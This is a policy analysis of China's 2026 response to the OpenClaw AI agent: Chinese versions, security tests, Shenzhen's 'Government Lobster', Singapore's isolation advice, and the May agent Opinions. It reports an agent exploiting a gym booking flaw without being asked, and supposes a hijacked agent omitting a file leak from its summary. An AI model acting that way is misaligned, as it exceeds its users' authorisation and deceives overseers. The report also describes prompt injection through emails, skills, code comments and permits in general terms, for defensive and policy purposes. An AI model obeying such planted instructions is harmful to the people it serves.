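A Nikkei Asia article that KrASIA republished in mid-March makes the usual argument for switching to Chinese versions. They replace OpenClaw's "brain" with a Chinese language model, so the data stays on the user's machine or on servers in China. The article concludes that this should address many of Beijing's data security concerns, but it cites no official for this, so it is probably the reporter's own inference. According to The Wire China (2026), dozens of Chinese companies had released similar tools within a few weeks, often by building OpenClaw into them, so buyers had plenty of choice.

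### What a Chinese model changes

Suppose the loan clerk's bank is choosing between three arrangements.

| | OpenClaw with Claude | A Chinese company's cloud version | OpenClaw with a Chinese model on the bank's own servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the model reads a loan file | Abroad, probably after a relay has copied it | On the provider's servers in China | Inside the bank |
| Whom Chinese regulators can act against | The bank and perhaps the relay | The bank and the provider | The bank |
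| Hidden instruction in an email | Can work | Can work | Can work |
| Malicious skill | Can work | Can work unless the provider blocks it | Can work |
| Files that a mistake could delete | Those on the clerk's computer | Those in the cloud workspace and any connected account | Those on the clerk's computer |

The first two rows support Nikkei's argument. A Chinese provider keeps the loan file in the country, which avoids illegal data exports. It also gives the bank and the regulator a company to hold responsible. OpenClaw's licence disclaims liability, so a bank that loses data through the original software is unlikely to be compensated. If it loses data through Tencent's product, it may have a claim under its contract, and the CAC can summon Tencent's managers.

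Nationality makes no difference to the next two rows, because a Chinese model can also follow instructions planted in an email or a skill.

Cloud versions such as MiniMax's MaxClaw and Volcano Engine's ArkClaw reduce one danger. They run on the provider's servers, so the agent has no direct access to the clerk's hard disk or the branch network. But the clerk has to upload whatever she wants the agent to read, which could still break the bank's own rules. At a ministry, uploading files this way would go against State Security's August advice.

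A "Chinese version" doesn't necessarily use a Chinese model either. Tencent's QClaw comes with Chinese models, but Wang and colleagues tested it with Claude Sonnet 4. A bank would have to check which model each copy used and stop staff from changing it.

### Security problems in the Chinese versions

Wang and colleagues' tests give no reason to think the Chinese versions are safer in general. When OpenClaw and Moonshot's KimiClaw ran on the same model, Kimi K2.5, 50 of the 205 attacks succeeded against OpenClaw and 84 against KimiClaw, though not every successful attack was harmful. The difference probably came from what Moonshot had built around the model.

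Two of the products had extra protection that worked less well than a buyer might expect. QClaw runs in a Tencent security environment with a sandbox from the company's PC Manager software, but it still did worst of the six products at protecting keys and preventing data leaks. A sandbox can keep an agent away from the rest of the computer, but it can't protect a key that the agent is allowed to read.

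KimiClaw's web page has a filter that refuses to send messages containing certain sensitive terms, such as the file path of a Linux system's user list. The filter checks what the user types, so it would not check a hidden instruction in a file that the agent opens later. In one test, KimiClaw followed instructions that the researchers had placed in the comments of a program it was reviewing.

The security company Qihoo 360 made a more basic mistake with Security Claw, its version of OpenClaw, which was supposed to protect users' credentials. In March, the installer turned out to contain a private key, which must stay secret because software uses it to prove that it owns an internet address. DomainTools' *Exposure of TLS Private Key for Myclaw 360* (2026) confirmed that the leaked key matched the product's certificate. TechSpot warned that criminals could use the key to impersonate the company,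 intercept traffic or take control of the agent.

According to Coinlive, 360 replied that the practical risk was limited because the address pointed only to the user's own computer, and that the certificate was no longer valid. If that is right, the leak probably harmed few people, but it is still an embarrassing error in a product meant to be the safer choice.

Running a Chinese model on the bank's own hardware has become more practical since then. In June, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which anyone can download. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, judged it probably the most capable downloadable model at the time, about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. However, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) called its safeguards and security "mixed". A bank could use it to keep loan files in the building, but would still need to test how well it resists planted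 instructions.

### Futian's "Government Lobster"

Shenzhen's Futian district began using an agent in its own offices just as the notices were going out. On 6 March, five days before Bloomberg's report, it released AI Digital Employee 2.0, informally known as the "Government Lobster". *Futian unveils AI Intelligent Employee 2.0* (Wei, 2026) describes a trial at community service centres.

The first is a change to a hygiene licence. The applicant uploads seven documents, including identity papers and permits. The agent downloads and checks them, then writes a report recommending a decision to the staff. This initial check used to take up to a working day and now takes minutes.

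The second is analyzing complaints. A researcher gives one command, and the agent sorts thousands of complaints about, for instance, cosmetic treatments. It looks for causes, compares the practices of other big cities and suggests improvements. This took two weeks to a month by hand.

People with an interest in the project reported these time savings. China Daily's *AI assists smart governance in Futian* (2026) quotes Xiao Yanghua, a Fudan University professor and chief scientist of the contractor, Shenzhen Aquaintelling Technology, and Li Xiaoming, who manages data for the district. Neither gave an error rate. The licence figure may also compare waiting time with working time, because an application can sit in a queue all day before a clerk spends ten minutes on it.

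The agent runs on the government's external network, according to China Daily's *Shenzhen's Futian district launches AI platform to advance government operational efficiency* (2026). Despite its name, this network is separate from the public internet and carries unclassified government business. Classified work belongs on an internal network. Rules from 2024 also require each department to assign a staff member to oversee the system and check its results. Futian's earlier assistants, which used DeepSeek's model, each had a human "guardian" who was responsible for any mistakes.

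It is doubtful that the Government Lobster is OpenClaw. China Daily calls it a localised version, and Xiao described the agents as equipped with OpenClaw. But Wei reports that a Shenzhen company developed the core, DinTal Claw, independently. GenericAgent's *Minimal self-evolving autonomous agent framework*, the page of a separate open-source project, lists Dintal Claw among its releases and describes it as "GenericAgent-powered". China Daily's description of the core also fits GenericAgent. It says the core has nine tools and became public in mid-January, while GenericAgent has seven tools plus two for managing memory and came out on 11 January. Aquaintelling staff also work on GenericAgent.

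GenericAgent has about 3,300 lines of core code, while its developers say OpenClaw has around 530,000. The Government Lobster therefore probably contains little or no OpenClaw code. "Lobster" was a popular name for AI agents that week.

The smaller program is easier to inspect, but it isn't necessarily less powerful. One of GenericAgent's seven tools runs any code the model writes, so the agent can install software or create new tools. Another tool asks the user for confirmation, but the model decides when to call it, so an agent that has been tricked might not use it. GenericAgent's public page describes only the general program, so Futian may have added stricter controls that aren't listed there.

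In the licence task, an applicant could hide a sentence in a permit telling any AI system to recommend approval. Human review has to catch this, because the document arrives through the normal application form and the network's defences won't stop it. A clerk who reads only the agent's report may approve an application with a missing permit. She would notice the missing permit if she opened the seven documents, but that would repeat the agent's work and lose most of the time saved.

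Futian's project does not clearly conflict with the notices, which reportedly concerned what staff installed on office devices. The district government commissioned the agent, put it on its own network and made named staff responsible for it, so the project also complied with the NVDB's advice against unapproved agents. The project would conflict with the notices if Futian had received one of the outright bans and the ban's "related apps" included every similar agent, but no public evidence shows either. China Daily was still promoting the project on 13 March, two days after Bloomberg's report, and Xiao said government departments across the country were asking for his company's agents.

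### What isolation, limited access and approval can do

The second alternative to a ban is to keep the agent but restrict it. IMDA, Singapore's digital regulator, gives the most detailed public advice on doing this with OpenClaw. It recommends isolating the agent, limiting its access and requiring a person to approve its actions.

Isolation means running the agent on a separate machine or in a separate cloud account. If the clerk runs her agent on a spare laptop and it deletes everything it can find, she loses only what is on that laptop. If an attacker takes over the agent, a separate network makes the bank's other computers harder to reach. IMDA warns that a container alone may not be enough, because it shares parts of the host computer's operating system and an attacker can sometimes break out.

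A separate machine doesn't stop the agent from sending out the files it has been given. To prevent that, IMDA recommends passing all outgoing traffic through a proxy, a server that controls which outside services the agent can contact. The proxy would block an attacker's unknown website, but a message sent through the bank's approved email service might still get out, so the proxy has to inspect the contents as well. The kill switch, the logs and the network rules should also be kept where the agent cannot change them.

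Isolation protects other people's systems even less. TechSpot reports that an Australian man asked OpenClaw to book a morning gym class, and the agent found a flaw in the booking software and used it to jump the queue without being asked to. A sandbox around the man's computer would not have prevented this, because the agent needed access only to the gym's website.

Limiting access, or "least privilege", means giving the agent only what one task requires. IMDA advises companies to run several narrow agents instead of one that can do everything. The clerk could have one agent that reads mail but cannot open loan files, and another that works on loan files but never sees mail from strangers. An attacker who hid an instruction in an email could then steal little through the first agent.

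Access to keys can be limited too. In IMDA's preferred arrangement, the agent never holds a real key. It sends a request with a placeholder, and the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key from a secure store before forwarding the request. A thief who copies the agent's folder therefore gets no working keys. A hijacked agent can still make requests through the proxy while it is running, so the keys should be short-lived and allow only a few actions.

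Something outside the agent has to enforce these limits. In Wang and colleagues' tests, OpenClaw left its working folder when a file path pointed to a location above it, or when a shortcut inside the folder led to a protected file elsewhere. Running OpenClaw under an operating-system account without permission to open those files would prevent both.

Restricting the agent's access makes it less useful. To answer a customer's question about a loan, for example, the clerk has to move information between her two narrow agents herself. The researcher Colin Shea-Blymyer told Fortune (2026) that more access makes these systems more interesting and more dangerous.

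One agent can handle both the email and the loan file if it only drafts the reply and a person decides whether to send it. IMDA wants human approval for payments, deletion of critical data, changes to live systems and messages sent in the organisation's name. The software should block these actions until a person approves them. To test this, IMDA suggests telling the agent to "clean up the folder" and checking that it shows a preview and waits.

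The clerk is much more likely to read what she approves if she has fewer actions to approve. Suppose she makes 20 requests a day, each with six tool calls, and needs 30 seconds to read a proposed action properly. Approving every call would take her an hour a day. If she had to approve only calls that send or delete something, and each request included one, approval would take ten minutes.

### What Singapore and others chose

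Singapore did not ban OpenClaw. On 28 May, its Cyber Security Agency (CSA) turned IMDA's advice into two short checklists. CSA's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026) advises individuals to keep passwords, financial records and personal information out of the agent's reach. The checklist for organisations is longer and includes dedicated credentials, a proxy, complete logs and tests of whether the controls work. After a compromise, they should rebuild the agent's environment from a clean copy and check its memory, because a restart would leave planted instructions in place.

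Both Singaporean agencies also tell organisations to avoid the open-source form of OpenClaw in mission-critical environments and on systems that handle sensitive data, which covers much of the work in a bank or ministry. Their advice therefore differs less in practice from the stricter Chinese notices than the words "ban" and "responsible deployment" suggest. In both countries the loan clerk should not have OpenClaw on her everyday computer. But a Singaporean bank can choose to set up an isolated trial, which a Chinese bank under one of the outright bans apparently could not do.

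The documents also differ in purpose, since Singapore published general advice for anyone and the Chinese notices were instructions from the state to its own staff. CNCERT's public guide of 22 March, which IMDA lists among its references, is a fairer comparison for the Singaporean advice. They share much of their advice, including using a separate device and limiting privileges.

The Chinese University of Hong Kong told users not to install OpenClaw "nor its variants" on machines connected to the campus network, which would also rule out Chinese versions (CUHK, 2026). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, likened OpenClaw to a virus in February, but by May the company was testing ClawPilot, a desktop product based on it. A company can reasonably keep the public version off its ordinary computers while it builds a version it controls.

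Some Chinese organisations seem to have done the same. According to a guide from the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA, 2026), pilots were under way in finance, manufacturing and government by about mid-April, using private installations, isolated internal networks and minimal permissions. The guide's main contributors include CAICT (MIIT's research institute) and Tencent's cloud company, which sells such installations. The guide is good evidence that the industry considered conditional use acceptable a month after the notices, but weaker evidence of how many banks or ministries took part.

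Security companies saw a market in customers who were hesitant to use OpenClaw. 环球网 reported that on 16 March Qi An Xin released an OpenClaw guide for government and business users, along with a product called Lobster Security Companion. Its chairman, Qi Xiangdong, said these customers wanted to use the agent but did not dare to. The company also counted nearly 750,000 skills on four large platforms, with 21,000 more added every day. No IT department could review that many, so an employer that allows skills would need a short list of approved ones.

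### OpenClaw 2.0

The original software has also changed since the notices, with the release of OpenClaw 2.0 (officially version 2026.8.1) on 30 August. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) reports 933 contributors. The installer now looks for AI subscriptions, keys and local models already on the computer, which makes setup much easier.

Several of the security changes that TechSpot lists respond to problems from the spring:

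- OpenClaw masks requests for passwords and keys, so these secrets stay out of the chat history and away from the model.
- Users can see where a plugin came from before they install it.
- They can restrict the agent's file access to its working folder.
- A one-time approval for an automated job expires if the job's behaviour changes.

The sandbox is still off by default, which Brandon Vigliarolo (2026) criticised in The Register, a British technology site, the day after the release. He also objected that OpenClaw does not encrypt its stored secrets on disk, and that shared sessions, which let several people work with one agent, lack security boundaries for files and the network. His main complaint was that the project had made the agent easier to install without making it safe by default. This matters for the notices because an employee who installs the program without asking anyone will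 usually keep the default settings.

Rudolph, who announced the release for the project, did not mention the sandbox. The closest thing to a reply is an earlier post by Steinberger on OpenClaw's blog, with figures from the end of April. He advised companies to separate agents and credentials, as the project's documentation does, and to turn on sandboxing. He also argued that the number of reported flaws exaggerated the danger, because the developers had closed 746 of 1,309 reports as invalid, including 95 of the 109 labelled critical. The developers were judging their own software, though they still found 14 critical reports serious enough to publish.

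In the same post Steinberger complained about *Agents of Chaos*, a paper in which 20 researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks. He said they had given the agents administrator rights, disabled the guardrails and used no sandbox, then presented the results as what ordinary users get. His complaint about the guardrails is fair, but the researchers used the default sandbox setting.

His advice to companies is sensible, and in giving it he largely concedes the case against casual office use. The United Nations University (UNU) is blunter, calling OpenClaw's single-user design a security failure at the scale of an organisation.

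Rudolph's post also gives an example of what 2.0 leaves unchanged. A user's brother sends a message asking which iPad the user bought for their father. The user tells the agent to find the answer, and it searches the mailbox for the receipt and replies to the brother. This errand involves all three elements of the lethal trifecta. It is convenient between brothers but risky in a bank, where the message would come from a stranger asking about a loan.

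### A ban or conditions

Conditions can replace a ban where someone is able to enforce them. The head office of a large state bank probably already has outgoing proxies, managed accounts and a security team that can test an agent after each update, so it could reasonably adopt IMDA's list. That would be unrealistic for a county tax office, which may have one technician and would find a rule against installation easier to follow and check. Such differences could explain why some of the March notices were bans and others required approval, though it is unclear from the sources which employers received which.

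Timing also favoured a ban at first, because business versions with stronger controls, such as Baidu's DuMate and Tencent's ClawPro, appeared only after the notices. In early March an IT department would have had to build most of the controls itself, around a program that was changing every few days. A temporary ban gave it time to test the new products. By December that reason had largely gone, and a bank would need another to keep refusing even an isolated trial with invented customer data.

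The clerk, however, cannot isolate her everyday computer and still do her job on it, so a ban on installing OpenClaw there remains reasonable. The ban should cover Chinese versions with the same access.

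## Whether promotion and restriction form one policy

In one week of March 2026, Longgang district proposed to refund up to 40 per cent of what local companies spent on OpenClaw, and news outlets reported notices telling some staff at state banks not to install it. The central government may have intended both, or it may have noticed the software late, or its security bodies may have disagreed with the districts.

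### Three readings

On the two-track reading, the government wants agents to spread quickly through the market while protecting the state's own computers from them. *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026), by Trivium China, a consultancy that follows Chinese policy, describes a "familiar dual-track playbook" of speeding up development while strengthening security, but it is discussing a policy document of 8 May, not the notices. Cheng's *China's OpenClaw push* (2026), written for the consultancy Sinolytics and dated 25 March, applied a similar idea to OpenClaw itself under the heading "Local sprint, central boundary". Cheng counted six districts that had published subsidy drafts within a week. Beijing and Shanghai had offered no money for OpenClaw, and Cheng thought they were mainly setting boundaries.

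If this reading is right, the restrictions would cover state workplaces but not private companies. Central bodies would promote agents while warning about them, and would not object to the subsidies. The policy would also predate the OpenClaw craze.

Kendra Schaefer, also of Trivium, told Bloomberg that regulators were catching up with adoption. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), a newsletter from an AI safety organisation, supports her account. It describes a series of ad hoc warnings about OpenClaw and a later move towards more systematic rules. If she is right, warnings should come after OpenClaw became popular, different bodies should give different orders, and general rules should replace the emergency measures within months.

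The conflict reading is that central security bodies and growth-seeking districts wanted different things. It has no obvious proponent, though Trivium China's 12 March headline, *Beijing throws cold water on the OpenClaw frenzy* (2026), comes close. Cheng offers a motive for the districts, which used to compete for companies and workers and now also compete over how many agents run in their area and how much computing those agents use. If there was a conflict, we would expect central bodies to have pressed the districts to withdraw or rewrite their drafts, and the districts to have resisted or looked for a way around the pressure.

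Trivium has supplied material for all three readings, at different times and about different documents, so they may be less exclusive than they look.

### February to May 2026, side by side

| Date | Promotion | Warnings and restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | | MIIT warns about badly configured installations |
| Early March | The government's annual work report calls for agents to spread faster | |
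| 6 March | Futian releases its "Government Lobster" | |
| 7 March | Longgang publishes its subsidy draft | |
| 9 March | The Wuxi high-tech zone follows | A university in Wuhan bars OpenClaw from office servers |
| 10 March | | CNCERT issues its alert |
| 11 March | At least five more cities and districts have published drafts by now | The NVDB publishes its twelve points; Bloomberg reports the notices |
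| 12 and 13 March | | An MIIT institute warns factories; the police ministry's centre warns users in general |
| 16 March | Guangdong province issues a plan for one-person companies | |
| 22 March | | CNCERT and an industry association publish their practice guide |
| 29 April | A contest in Lin-gang, Shanghai, promises every entrant an OpenClaw agent | |
| 8 May | Three central bodies issue opinions promoting agents | The same document sets out controls on them |

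The notices are hard to place in this table because Bloomberg's report gives only the latest date they could have been sent. Some may have gone out days earlier, so it is unclear whether they were a response to the subsidy drafts.

The public warnings fit the reading that officials were catching up fairly well. Four official bodies published advice between 10 and 13 March, just after the queues in Shenzhen, and they disagreed on how much an agent should be allowed to do. But at least one ministry, MIIT, had already warned about the software on 5 February, a month before the first subsidy draft.

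There is little sign of open conflict between the local governments promoting OpenClaw and the central bodies restricting it. Longgang published its draft three days before CNCERT's alert, so it was hardly defying the alert. The weeks after 11 March are a better test, and during them Guangdong announced its plan and Lin-gang kept promoting OpenClaw by name. No central body is known to have told a district to withdraw a draft. This is only moderate evidence that there was no conflict, because Chinese officials could easily settle such a disagreement by telephone.

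The two sets of measures also affected mostly different people. A private company in Longgang could apply for a subsidy and a clerk at a state bank could obey a notice without conflict. The main overlap was Longgang's proposed reward for using OpenClaw in government offices.

The strongest evidence for the two-track reading is a guide to the use of AI models in government that the CAC and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) issued in October 2025, before OpenClaw existed. *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application*, a translation from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, summarises it. The guide encourages government offices at every level to use AI for paperwork, surveillance and forecasting. It also warns them against adopting models haphazardly and urges lower-level governments to use the same systems as the offices above them. An official who downloaded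 OpenClaw on her own initiative in March was doing roughly what the guide had advised against five months earlier.

In December 2025, CAICT and Peking University published *政务智能体发展研究报告* (2025), a report on agents in government. Its foreword notes that central documents called for the safe and orderly advance of AI in government and also encouraged offices to explore agents.

### The Implementation Opinions of 8 May

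The CAC, the NDRC and MIIT jointly issued the Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents on 8 May, about two months after the notices. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates all 38 numbered measures into English in full.

The Opinions define agents as "intelligent systems capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution". OpenClaw easily fits this definition because it reads mail and files, keeps notes, chooses its next step, talks to its owner and runs commands, though the Opinions don't mention it by name.

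The sixth measure divides decisions into three levels:

- decisions that only the user may make
- decisions that the agent may make once the user has authorised them
- decisions that the agent may make by itself

Users keep the right to know what the agent does autonomously and the final say over it, and the agent must not exceed what they have authorised. The Opinions give no examples, but at the loan clerk's bank, the first level might include approving a loan, the second emailing a customer, and the third sorting the morning's messages. OpenClaw's default settings fit this scheme badly because the program runs commands without asking. If a hijacked agent sent out a loan file and omitted this from its summary, it would violate the clerk's right to know and exceed her authorisation.

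The longest part of the document lists 19 areas where the three bodies want agents to spread:

| Field | Areas of use |
|---|---|
| Scientific research | Research exploration; R&D assistance |
| Industry | Manufacturing; energy and resources; transport; agriculture; financial services |
| Consumption | Apps and devices; culture and tourism; commercial services |
| Public welfare | Education; healthcare; human resources; information services |
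| Social governance | Government services; courts; public safety; city management; tendering |

In finance, the Opinions call for agents that help assess credit applications, monitor transactions, and detect card fraud and money laundering. In government, agents are to help with administrative approvals, answer policy questions around the clock, and tell people about services before they ask. The central bodies that oversee CNCERT and the NVDB were therefore promoting agents in the same two kinds of workplace that the notices restricted. This fits poorly with any version of the two-track reading in which Beijing simply wants to keep agents out of the state.

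Under the eleventh measure, the CAC and the regulator of each industry are to decide which uses are permissible in "sensitive sectors and key industries". They can then require companies to register products, submit them for testing and recall faulty ones. For lower-risk fields, such as entertainment and office work, the Opinions rely on self-assessment, reporting and rules made by platforms and industry associations.

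It is unclear which rules would apply to an agent that summarises a bank clerk's email. Summarising email is office work, but a bank is probably in a sensitive sector. The agent would face only light rules if regulators classify it by task, but it might need testing and registration if they classify it by employer. The notices applied to particular employers, regardless of what staff wanted to do with the software.

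These duties are instructions to regulators. No company has to register an agent under the eleventh measure until regulators decide which uses it covers and how registration works. Much of the rest of the text is about studying, exploring and encouraging things. It includes plans for platforms where agents would register a digital identity and for security standards on agents' extension tools, such as OpenClaw's skills.

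The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an interview with a CAC official published the same day, explains the purpose of the opinions. It says that agents' autonomy and broad permissions had brought privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control, so the government had to "coordinate development and security". This is the clearest official statement of a two-track policy on agents, but it came after the notices and does not mention them, so it can't prove that the same idea lay behind them.

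Geopolitechs summarises the approach as "deploy first, govern along the way", which is partly a two-track reading and partly a catching-up one.

### The mistaken date of 15 July

The Opinions contain no effective date and no penalties. An AI-assisted note about them wrongly says that they became enforceable on 15 July 2026.

The date belongs to a different set of rules, the interim measures on AI services that offer sustained, human-like emotional interaction. The CAC and four other departments issued them on 10 April, and they took effect on 15 July (Jiang, 2026, *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*). They target products such as AI companions. According to Concordia AI, the final version explicitly excludes everyday tools such as productivity assistants, which would normally include OpenClaw.

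*Are we human?* (Chen, 2026), an article in the South China Morning Post, reported that ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen were disabling human-like custom agents before the deadline. The Chinese word for these characters, *zhinengti*, is also the word for agents in the title of the Opinions. A reader or a language model could easily misread a headline about Chinese companies shutting down "agents" because of new rules as meaning that the Opinions had come into force.

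### Rules and enforcement from June to December

Most of what followed was voluntary. In June, China published seven national standards on how agents identify themselves, describe their abilities, find one another and call tools. *智能体互联网从概念走向落地，首套国家级标准体系出炉* (2026), from the business news outlet Yicai (第一财经), lists them as GB/Z 185-2026. The GB/Z prefix marks guidance documents, which companies may ignore unless a contract or another rule makes them binding.

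Such an identity could help a bank find out whose agent requested a loan file, but not whether a hidden instruction prompted the request.

The standards also give some reason to doubt the catching-up reading. More than 100 experts from over 70 companies, universities and institutes helped write them, according to Xinhua's *工业和信息化部：依托标准牵引智能体技术创新* (2026). That work is unlikely to have started only after the queues in Shenzhen and finished by June. Part of China's policy on agents was probably under way before OpenClaw became popular, even if OpenClaw then made it more urgent.

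Security work was less advanced. In the spring, TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, published a 90-page report describing 11 threats from agents. It proposed eight new standards, six of them for the next one to two years, according to Concordia AI. Banks that want an official security standard for agents may therefore have to wait until 2027 or 2028.

Companies signed two pacts in the meantime. In July, the China Internet Association released one on protecting personal information in AI agents, which involved Baidu and other companies, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026). On 4 November, 20 organisations led by CAICT published a wider convention. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists its eight commitments, which range from stronger defences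 against attack to faster use of agents in industry. An article carried by DoNews notes that the convention is not binding.

In September the government also issued version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. The title of China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) suggests that the framework covers the risks of agents.

MIIT's notice of 6 November probably matters more to manufacturers. It applies to phones, tablets, wearables and other telecoms devices with an agent already installed, according to Xinhua's *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026). The ministry will assess the devices' risks and refine the tests they must go through before connecting to China's networks. Manufacturers must manage what the agent can access, and experts must review plans to add or upgrade agents on devices already in use. App developers are also to declare whether they let agents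 operate their apps. The notice would not stop an employee from downloading OpenClaw onto an office laptop, because it covers agents that come with the device.

No enforcement figures specific to agents are available. Officials in Beijing removed 57 apps and 2,337 accounts during the CAC's campaign against misuse of AI, according to *十条举措让智能体更“能干”* (2026), an article in Science and Technology Daily (科技日报). Those figures cover AI products in general, and the campaign mainly targeted harmful content. There is no public sign so far of a recall or fine under the Opinions. A binding law also seems some way off. The State Council's 2026 legislative plan called for faster work on AI legislation, according to China Policy, but two state media articles in April argued against a single comprehensive AI law for now.

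Local governments, meanwhile, kept promoting AI. Chongqing's AI plan of 31 July, *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), repeats the national adoption target for 2030. By early September the city of Beijing had issued ten measures to promote agents. A city official said that qualifying projects, such as computing installations and software upgrades, could receive up to 30 million yuan. The city also promised different levels of regulation for different kinds of agent.

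Beijing's offer is higher than any made for OpenClaw in March, and it came from one of the two cities that Cheng had described as boundary-setters. Shanghai, the other, had given up that role earlier, if it ever had it, with the contest in Lin-gang. The two cities' silence in early March may have been due to caution about one new program, or to slower drafting.

### Agents in state offices after the notices

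State institutions kept adopting agents, mostly ones that a supplier had built or adapted for a particular job. Xinhua's *智能体加速落地，“数字员工”走进千行百业* (2026) describes a Baidu agent used in the Qiaokou district of Wuhan. Neighbourhood workers type in a resident's request, and the agent drafts an answer from local policies and rules. It then sorts the request, creates a work order and sends it to the right office. The CAC republished the article on its website in November.

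Beijing Tiantan Hospital, a public hospital, uses an agent to draft reports on brain scans. 央视新闻's *智能体多场景“上岗” 激活创新创业新动能* (2026), a state television report, reports that a draft takes under a minute, compared with 15 to 20 minutes for a doctor to read a scan. This comparison overstates the time saved, because doctors still check every draft. The reported accuracy is nearly 90 per cent. If that means about one draft in ten has a mistake, doctors have to correct 40 to 50 drafts on a day with 400 to 500 scans.

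Shanghai chose a central platform. In an undated tender, the city offers up to 66 million yuan for a set of shared government agents, to be built on its own AI model platform by the end of 2027. The supplier must also meet "XC" rules. XC usually stands for China's programme to replace foreign technology in state computer systems. Shanghai's plan is very close to the October 2025 guide's recommendation that many offices share one system, so that officials don't need to find their own.

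Banks and other financial companies seem to have moved in the same direction. A manager at the software company TRS told 中国经济周刊 (2026), in *“全民养虾”退潮！*, that TRS had installed an agent at a financial institution to clean up data. The manager said the agent does a first pass in two days and staff confirm the result, whereas the whole job used to take three people a month. TRS sells the product, so this is a favourable account.

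The same article, from the magazine China Economic Weekly, has the best available evidence that some officials used OpenClaw for real work. Gao Fei, an expert at the security company Sangfor, said his company had found government staff feeding internal documents and statistics to copies of OpenClaw on their own machines because it was convenient. He named no office and gave no dates, so these cases may predate the notices. Sangfor also has a commercial interest in such concerns. But in June Gao was still calling for a survey of agents in critical infrastructure and an approved list for core government systems, which suggests he did not think the March notices had dealt with the problem.

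### Usage after March

Xinhua reported that the share of Chinese companies using agents rose from 17.3 per cent at the end of 2024 to 40.3 per cent in the first half of 2026. It cited an unnamed survey and didn't explain what counts as using an agent. It also gave no figure for March, so the data don't measure the effect of the notices, but they make it unlikely that the notices stopped companies in general from adopting agents.

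Adoption rose 23 percentage points in about 18 months. If the survey measured the same thing as the national target of 70 per cent by 2027, adoption would have to rise another 30 points in the 18 months to the end of that year. The target should be easier to reach because it also counts smart devices, and people may get an agent by buying a new phone.

Companies are less sure that agents are profitable. Xinhua cites a global survey by the accounting firm KPMG in which 88 per cent of companies had built agents into their systems, but only 24 per cent had made a return on the investment.

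OpenClaw, by contrast, declined. By June one experienced user had boasted online of deleting every trace of it, though people in the industry still credited it with showing the public what an agent could do. The Express Tribune's *AI agents clock in at Chinese farms, factories, firms* (2026), an article from the state news agency Xinhua republished in Pakistan on 29 November, also presented OpenClaw's rise as a cause of the boom in workplace agents. The notices may have contributed to its decline in state offices, but cost and better Chinese products are enough to explain most of the decline elsewhere.

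### Which reading fits best

The two-track reading fits best if the tracks are separated by how an agent was adopted, rather than by market and state. The government promoted agents in both, but it treated an agent that an institution had chosen, tested and put someone in charge of very differently from one that an employee had installed alone. The October 2025 guide makes roughly this distinction, and so do the notices that allowed OpenClaw with approval. The outright bans fit less well, since they left IT departments no way to approve a copy for office use.

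The view that regulators were catching up explains the timing better. If the government had fully prepared for OpenClaw, it would not have needed to issue four sets of advice in four days or order staff to declare what they had already installed. The general policy probably came first, and regulators then had to apply it quickly to a program that ordinary employees could download for free.

The conflict reading is the weakest of the three. MIIT warned about OpenClaw and later called for faster development of one-person companies, so a single ministry held both aims. Officials may still have worked against each other, even without a dispute over policy. A Longgang official has an adoption target to meet, while the head of a bank's Party committee answers for leaks, and each can follow Beijing's instructions while making the other's job harder.

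Some doubt remains because almost any mixture of subsidies and warnings would look like a two-track policy. Beijing's silence about the district drafts could mean approval, or that nobody senior had read them. Longgang may have let its draft lapse under pressure or because interest had faded. A notice citing the October 2025 guide would suggest a plan, and an instruction telling Longgang to drop OpenClaw would suggest a conflict, but neither has become public.
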